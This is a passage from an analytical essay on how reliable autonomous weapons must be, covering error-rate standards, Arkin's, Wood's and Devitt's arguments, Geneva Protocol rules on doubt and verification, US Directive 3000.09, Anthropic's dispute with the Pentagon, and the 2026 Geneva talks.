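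Outsiders can now see less of what the testers find, because on 30 July 2026 the office restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. The official reason, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of US weaknesses. That danger is real, but it could more easily justify removing particular details than withdrawing every report. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), and two members of Congress have demanded an explanation.

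Monitoring after deployment could make up for some of the testing that a fast programme skips. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects are too few to reliably estimate percentages for the rest, and some of the ten were still at an early stage.

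The Pentagon also plans to judge autonomous systems by results in the field. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of a new programme, Project Agincourt, wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military buys in quantity. Field results are valuable because no test range fully reproduces a war. But if they count only the targets a weapon destroyed, then, like hit rates, they leave out how many of those targets were harmless.

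## How reliable is reliable enough, and who decides?

Even a complete count of a weapon's mistakes would not settle how many an army may accept. People propose different standards, and a weapon can meet one and fail another. Many say the weapon should do at least as well as a person. Others would set a maximum error rate, require enough certainty about each target, or refuse to let a machine decide, however rarely it errs.

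### As good as a human

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case that machines could do better than people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, feels no fear or anger, and can combine information from more sources than a soldier can. He also thought it could avoid the mistake of the USS Vincennes crew, who interpreted new readings to fit what they already believed. His designs included an "ethical governor", software meant to block any attack that would break the laws of war.

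Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq as evidence of how people behave. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. But the survey is evidence of misconduct, not misidentification. A machine that never mistreats anyone in anger may still mistake a sickle for a rifle, and an ethical governor can protect civilians only if the software recognises them as civilians. Arkin was describing what future machines might achieve, and he supported a moratorium on their use until they could achieve it.

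Testers need a human error rate to check whether a machine has reached the human standard, but armies seldom measure one. Suppose an air force finds that its pilots wrongly attacked 5 of 5,000 friendly aircraft in realistic exercises, a rate of 0.1%. With so few errors, the true rate could easily be between 0.03% and 0.23%. A machine known to err 0.1% of the time might therefore err three times as often as the pilots, or less than half as often. Wartime records are even less useful for estimating the rate, because nobody counts the encounters that ended without a shot.

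On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. In its official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missiles fired from the ground or from another aircraft. A day later, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal a single F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles. Central Command would not comment on either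 account while it investigated. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service figures still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses in September.

If the Journal's account is right, a trained person made this mistake despite having a better chance to check the target than any Patriot crew had. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at it. A missing reply would not justify an attack unless the aircraft also showed hostile intent. But Kuwaiti forces were expecting an attack, as the crews of the Patriot batteries and USS Gettysburg had been. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and more drones had reportedly just entered Kuwaiti airspace.

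If a ground battery fired instead, the same loss would count against an air-defence system and its crew. Until investigators publish who fired, nobody can use the incident to compare humans with machines. Even then, it would be unclear whether to count three errors, one for each jet, or a single error by a pilot who misjudged a whole formation.

The result also depends on which human the machine is compared with. A machine that outperforms an exhausted conscript may do worse than a rested specialist. A lower error count can also hide a new kind of mistake. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten people who looked armed in poor light, and machines in the same position would kill five, all of whom were surrendering. The machines make half as many errors, but no army could lawfully use a weapon it knows will attack people who surrender.

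### The weapon and its users together

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that the right test compares soldiers who have autonomous weapons with soldiers who have conventional ones, rather than a machine with a person. An army never uses a weapon in isolation, so a weapon's reliability depends on the task and on who is using it. A drone that recognises only ships might be reliable enough when a careful crew sends it over a closed stretch of sea for 15 minutes, but far too unreliable when a careless crew sends it into a fishing ground for a day.

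This comparison includes effects that tests of the machine alone miss, such as a change in how often a unit attacks. Suppose a unit with rifles carries out 500 engagements a year and 1% of them are false, which makes five false engagements. With autonomous weapons, its error rate falls to 0.5%, but it carries out 2,000 engagements, so it makes ten false ones. Twice as many innocent people are attacked even though the error rate has halved. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the additional 1,500 engagements achieved, which the error rate does not measure.

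Wood is right that the users matter, as every accident in which a crew misunderstood its equipment shows. But the approach would be a lot of work for testers, who would have to measure each unit with and without the weapon, on each kind of mission, and again whenever the crew or the software changed. Manufacturers could also use it as an excuse, since they can blame almost any false engagement on users who chose the wrong task. Wood concludes that a simple reliability assessment of the machine cannot settle whether armies may use autonomous weapons. By that reasoning, neither a low error rate nor a high one is enough to decide the question.

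### A fixed maximum error rate

A fixed limit on failures can be set without knowing how often humans make the same mistake. Civil aviation has such a limit for software whose failure could destroy an airliner, and the laws of war have one for mines. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, armies may scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery only if the mines are built so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days and no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

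Testers can check these limits because a mine's timer works the same way whoever is nearby. They can put 10,000 mines in a desert, wait 120 days and count the failures. A false engagement rate depends on what the weapon encounters, so a treaty that set a limit of one in 10,000 would also have to specify how many airliners, friendly jets with dead transponders and farmers carrying tools the test must include. A government could make a weapon pass by choosing easy cases. It could also choose whichever unit gives the lower rate, since the same weapon may have a low error rate per object observed and a high one per shot fired.

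An average can also hide reckless individual decisions. Suppose a limit allows 1% of engagements to be false. A weapon engages 990 targets that are each 99.9% likely to be threats, and ten that are each only 40% likely. The expected number of false engagements is about one in the first group and six in the second. That is seven in 1,000, which is within the limit, even though each of the last ten targets was probably harmless.

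Limits also need somebody to enforce them. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017, with the deadline close and too few replacements available, it let commanders keep using the older ones. Airlines cannot relax their safety limits like this because a separate regulator sets them. A military that sets its own limit can drop it when it becomes inconvenient, and the civilians at risk have no say.

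### Enough certainty about each target

A standard that applied to each target would have forbidden those ten engagements. The threshold rule is one such standard. A weapon that fires only above 91% never attacks anyone it rates as 60% likely to be harmless, but this protects people only if the weapon's probabilities are right.

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a moral reason to care about certainty in each case. In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015), he argued that killing an innocent person is worse when the killer had more reason to think the victim was innocent. Suppose two weapons each kill one innocent person. The evidence made the first target 95% likely to be a fighter and the second 60% likely. In Lazar's view, the second killing is worse because it showed less regard for what the victim was owed.

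Philosophers disagree about whether the required certainty should vary with what is at stake. Lazar has argued that moral theories based on individual rights can still weigh possible wrongs by their probability, much as decision theory weighs losses. On such an approach, a greater danger to others can justify acting on weaker evidence. Adil Haque, a legal scholar at Rutgers University, argues that the risk to civilians should not simply be balanced against the risk to soldiers, because killing a civilian is worse than failing to prevent a death. He holds that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that the person they attack is a combatant.

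The difference matters for a ship's gun. In the earlier example of a missile and a two-person jet, counting lives alone gave a threshold of 0.06, so the gun could fire at something that was 94% likely to be the jet. Nobody could reasonably believe that such an object was a missile, so a rule like Haque's would forbid the shot. But some missiles would then get through, and the sailors might well ask why their deaths count for less. Haque's answer relies on the distinction between killing and letting die, which a designer cannot test and may not accept.

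### Being right for the right reason

A high probability may not be enough either. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 men in a valley are fighters. Software that marked every man as a threat with 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, even if it used no information about any particular man.

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) uses epistemology, the study of knowledge, to examine this kind of problem. Philosophers traditionally held that to know something, a person must believe it, be right, and have a good justification. Devitt applies these conditions to a soldier who must tell civilians from fighters. The soldier might conclude that a man is a civilian because the charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. If the man is a civilian, the soldier is right only by luck, because the charity treats fighters too.

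Even a justified belief can be right by luck. In another of Devitt's examples, a tank crew is about to fire at a building when a normally reliable data feed reports people walking in front of it. The enemy has faked the report, but civilians happen to be walking there. The crew has a true belief and a good reason for it, but the belief has no connection to the people outside. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published the first such examples in 1963.

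Devitt discusses a remedy from the philosopher Robert Nozick, called tracking. In this account, a belief counts as knowledge only if the believer would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. For a threat estimate, the test is whether the system would still have raised the alarm if the object had been harmless. The valley software fails because it would have marked a shepherd too. The second query to the Tornado over Kuwait in 2003 also fails, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder would not have answered either query. Weapons that treat everything in a closed area as hostile fail as well, unless somebody has checked that the area contains no civilians.

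In practice no sensor is perfectly sensitive, so tracking is a matter of degree, which testers can roughly measure by the false positive rate for harmless objects of the same kind in the same conditions. Nozick's question is still useful because it leads testers to examine the particular evidence behind an alarm instead of an average over easy cases. It also helps explain why a good record can mislead, since investigators who count only the results may judge a weapon reliable when it was right by luck and may not be right next time.

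Devitt thinks designers could use these conditions to determine when a weapon should stop, but does not argue for or against autonomous weapons. A drone might normally identify targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If jamming cut off the other two, the camera alone might not justify an attack, and the drone might have to withdraw, even if its recogniser still reported 95% confidence.

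### What the law says about doubt

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts some of its rules as customary law. Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

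The presumption applies only when attackers are in doubt, while the duty to verify obliges them to look for information that might raise a doubt. If the preliminary findings about the strike on the school in Minab are right, the planners had an old record that did not show a school, so they may have had no doubt for the presumption to resolve. A weapon whose only safeguard is to hold fire when its confidence is low would follow the presumption but could neglect the duty to verify.

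None of these articles gives a probability. If "doubt" meant any doubt at all, the required probability would be 1 and nobody could attack. If it meant only that the person was more likely than not to be a civilian, an army could attack 100 people who were each 51% likely to be fighters, and expect to kill 49 civilians. Most official interpretations fall between these two. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption for people applies only where "substantial doubt" remains. The UN tribunal that judged the siege of Sarajevo asked whether it was reasonable to believe, with the information available, that the target was a combatant. In its 2009 guidance, the Red Cross says the standard cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial and must reflect the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. In 2023 the Pentagon changed its law of war manual to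 tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

A programmer has to turn a word such as "reasonable", which a soldier can apply case by case, into a number. Choosing 0.91 instead of 0.95 is a legal judgement that the treaty leaves open, and a court might learn of it only after a disaster.

"Feasible" is also a flexible word. States usually take it to mean what is practically possible at the time, considering both military and humanitarian needs. A ship's crew with ten seconds to decide can check very little, while the crew of a drone that has followed a convoy for three hours can check a great deal. The word could also make the law stricter for machines than for soldiers, because a check that is too dangerous for a soldier may be feasible for a robot, such as moving closer to see whether a man is holding a gun or a broom.

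### When does anyone verify the target?

An operator may launch an autonomous weapon before anyone has identified the specific target. Suppose an operator sends a drone to find and destroy enemy army fuel trucks in an area of 20 square kilometres over the next two hours. At launch, the operator can establish that such trucks are lawful targets. But nobody can have checked that the truck the drone will attack belongs to the army and not to a farmer, because nobody has seen it yet.

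Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty to verify into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and picking out the particular person or object to attack. Because the last part concerns a specific target, such as one particular truck, Sari concludes that an operator cannot complete the duty when activating the weapon. By Sari's account, the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete it before launch. If both are right, no operator could lawfully launch a weapon that chooses its target from a category.

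Sari proposes to work out which parts a person performs and which the machine does. In the fuel truck example, a person decides what kind of truck is lawful to attack, and the drone matches what it sees against that description. Matching is a factual task whose errors engineers can measure. But facts and law are not always so separate. Matching a radar echo to a type of missile needs no legal judgement, while deciding whether a man with a rifle is taking part in the fighting needs both factual and legal judgement.

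The timing also affects the duty not to launch an attack that is likely to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. Sari points out that this comparison comes after verification, because it applies only to attacks on military objectives. An operator who does not know which truck the drone will choose also does not know whether that truck will be on an empty road or beside a bus queue. Limits on time and area narrow the possibilities, so they may be legally necessary as well as prudent.

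### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This is the closest the treaty comes to a reliability test. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective is unlawful, so an autonomous weapon that recognizes targets too poorly could in principle be unlawful.

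Courts have judged a weapon's accuracy in the setting where it was used rather than against a fixed figure. In 2007, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić over rocket attacks on Zagreb. At the range from which his forces fired, the rockets could land about a kilometre from their target. The judges found that the rockets could not hit specific targets and that firing them into a densely populated city was indiscriminate. The same rockets might have been lawful against an army in open country, which supports Wood's view that reliability depends on the use.

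But each state reviews its own weapons, the protocol sets no method, and states don't have to publish the results. Devitt hopes that tests for justified belief would make the reviews more systematic. A reviewer could ask which sources of evidence the weapon uses, whether they can fail together, and what the weapon does when it loses one. These questions would be useful even without an agreed error rate, but the government that wants the weapon would still be the one answering them.

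### No delegation at any error rate

Some people think no reliability figure would be enough. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases this view on his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a battle. Radio intercepts placed the enemy close by, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

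Ramos accepts that software might have helped him by comparing the sources and pointing out contradictions, but he objects to letting it decide. He argues that a soldier in close combat has to infer what people intend from context and social cues, while a computer only compares inputs with patterns it has learned. He thinks more data will not enable a computer to infer intent in this way.

Ramos's story is weak evidence for human judgement, since an experienced officer with good information got it wrong. It is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his. If an unsupervised machine engaged a target by mistake, the programmer, the buyer and the operator could each blame another. Ramos also allows that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, including structured airspace. But the Patriot shootdowns, the Gettysburg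 incident and the loss of the three F-15Es all happened in the air, so that exception needs more caution than he gives it.

Another argument is that an attack can be wrong even when it is lawful and the target is correctly identified. Devitt retells an account by Scharre, who served in Afghanistan before he wrote about autonomous weapons. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not consider shooting her, but a machine programmed to attack any lawful target might have shot her. Killing her would not count as a mistake in any error rate. A designer could forbid attacks on children, but the rule would work only in situations that the designer had foreseen and the sensors could recognise.

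Others object that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called such weapons "morally repugnant", according to NDTV. The UN human rights office raises a more practical concern, warning that weapons which target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless governments prohibit them, Anews reports. Such groups may use even a reliable weapon to attack civilians.

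The obvious objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that it could lead to more wrongful deaths. If human-controlled weapons wrongly killed ten people in a battle where autonomous ones would have wrongly killed five, the ban would have led to five more deaths. Someone who believes that machines must never decide to kill can accept this, just as many people refuse to torture even when it might save lives. But they should say so openly rather than rely only on the claim that machines are inaccurate, which may stop being true. The objection is hypothetical at present, since no published evidence establishes that autonomous weapons make fewer false engagements than human-controlled ones.

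A complete ban would also cover weapons that few people object to. Sari notes that systems like the Phalanx ship-defence gun, which entered service in 1980, have mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft where few civilians are present. Anews reports that the Red Cross would therefore prohibit only autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots makes a similar demand and would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

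Unpredictability is different from a high error rate. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 encounters, always because of a dead transponder, may be more predictable than one that errs once in 10,000 for reasons nobody understands. The owner of the first weapon can keep it away from damaged aircraft. A ban on targeting people would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot had misidentified their aircraft as a missile. Such a ban would also be hard to apply to a drone that attacks trucks with drivers inside.

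Nor does requiring a person to decide guarantee a real decision, since the reviewer may have no time or no independent evidence.

### Who decides in the United States

US policy on these weapons is set by Directive 3000.09, whose January 2023 version requires realistic testing, a legal review, and design that minimises the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive that approval, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for appropriate human judgment, which is a weaker standard than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want, and leaves those officials to decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

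The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects who has to ask for approval. The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or groups that an operator has selected. An official could classify the same drone either way, depending on whether "all trucks in this area" counts as a group the operator selected. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what they cover.

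The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, points towards less human involvement. It states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law whatever tools they use, so they are to blame for a false engagement, but the doctrine does not specify how reliable a tool has to be.

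In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and required AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. An annual review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly, but it also means the Pentagon could remove a safeguard within a year, without a vote in Congress.

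### A company that said no

A supplier can also decide that its product is not reliable enough. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for that purpose. He thought such weapons might become critical for national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

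According to Amodei, the Pentagon said it would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use", and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or force it to remove its restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was ordering the designation, and Anthropic said it would challenge this in court, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. These accounts come from one side of the dispute. When Bloomberg later asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

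The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government should make military decisions, and Amodei agrees that private companies should not. But manufacturers ordinarily say what their products cannot safely do, and Anthropic knows more about how its models fail than most buyers could. Its statement is weak because it gives no error rate, test or threshold, so an outsider cannot check the claim or tell what result would change the company's mind. The published research on language models' confidence supports caution, but most of it involved small models and trivia.

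The Pentagon's standard of "any lawful use" makes the law the limit, but the law sets no numerical limit on how often a weapon may be wrong. Unless government lawyers set one during a review, the standard depends on what the commander considers reasonable. If one supplier refuses, the Pentagon can look for another with less demanding terms.

### Geneva

An international rule would have to start with a definition. In June 2026, the chair of the government experts in Geneva described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its human operator. Delegates have argued for years over these verbs. If a weapon has to perform all three functions alone, a state could claim that its drone is exempt because a person had already identified the category of target. Sari considers the debate over the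 verbs misdirected because people always contribute something to identification and selection. Sari would define these weapons by how the work is divided between operator and machine.

The experts reached consensus in September on elements of a possible instrument, but left it to the review conference in November to decide whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that a majority of states wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference told the experts to "develop" an instrument instead. The conference's president said the next two years would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

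UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible because the experts may recommend one. The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. It pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, Anews reports.

Those 163 votes count for less in Geneva, where the convention's members decide by consensus and any one of them can block a protocol. The majority could negotiate a separate treaty, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a separate treaty on autonomous weapons would bind them only if they joined it.
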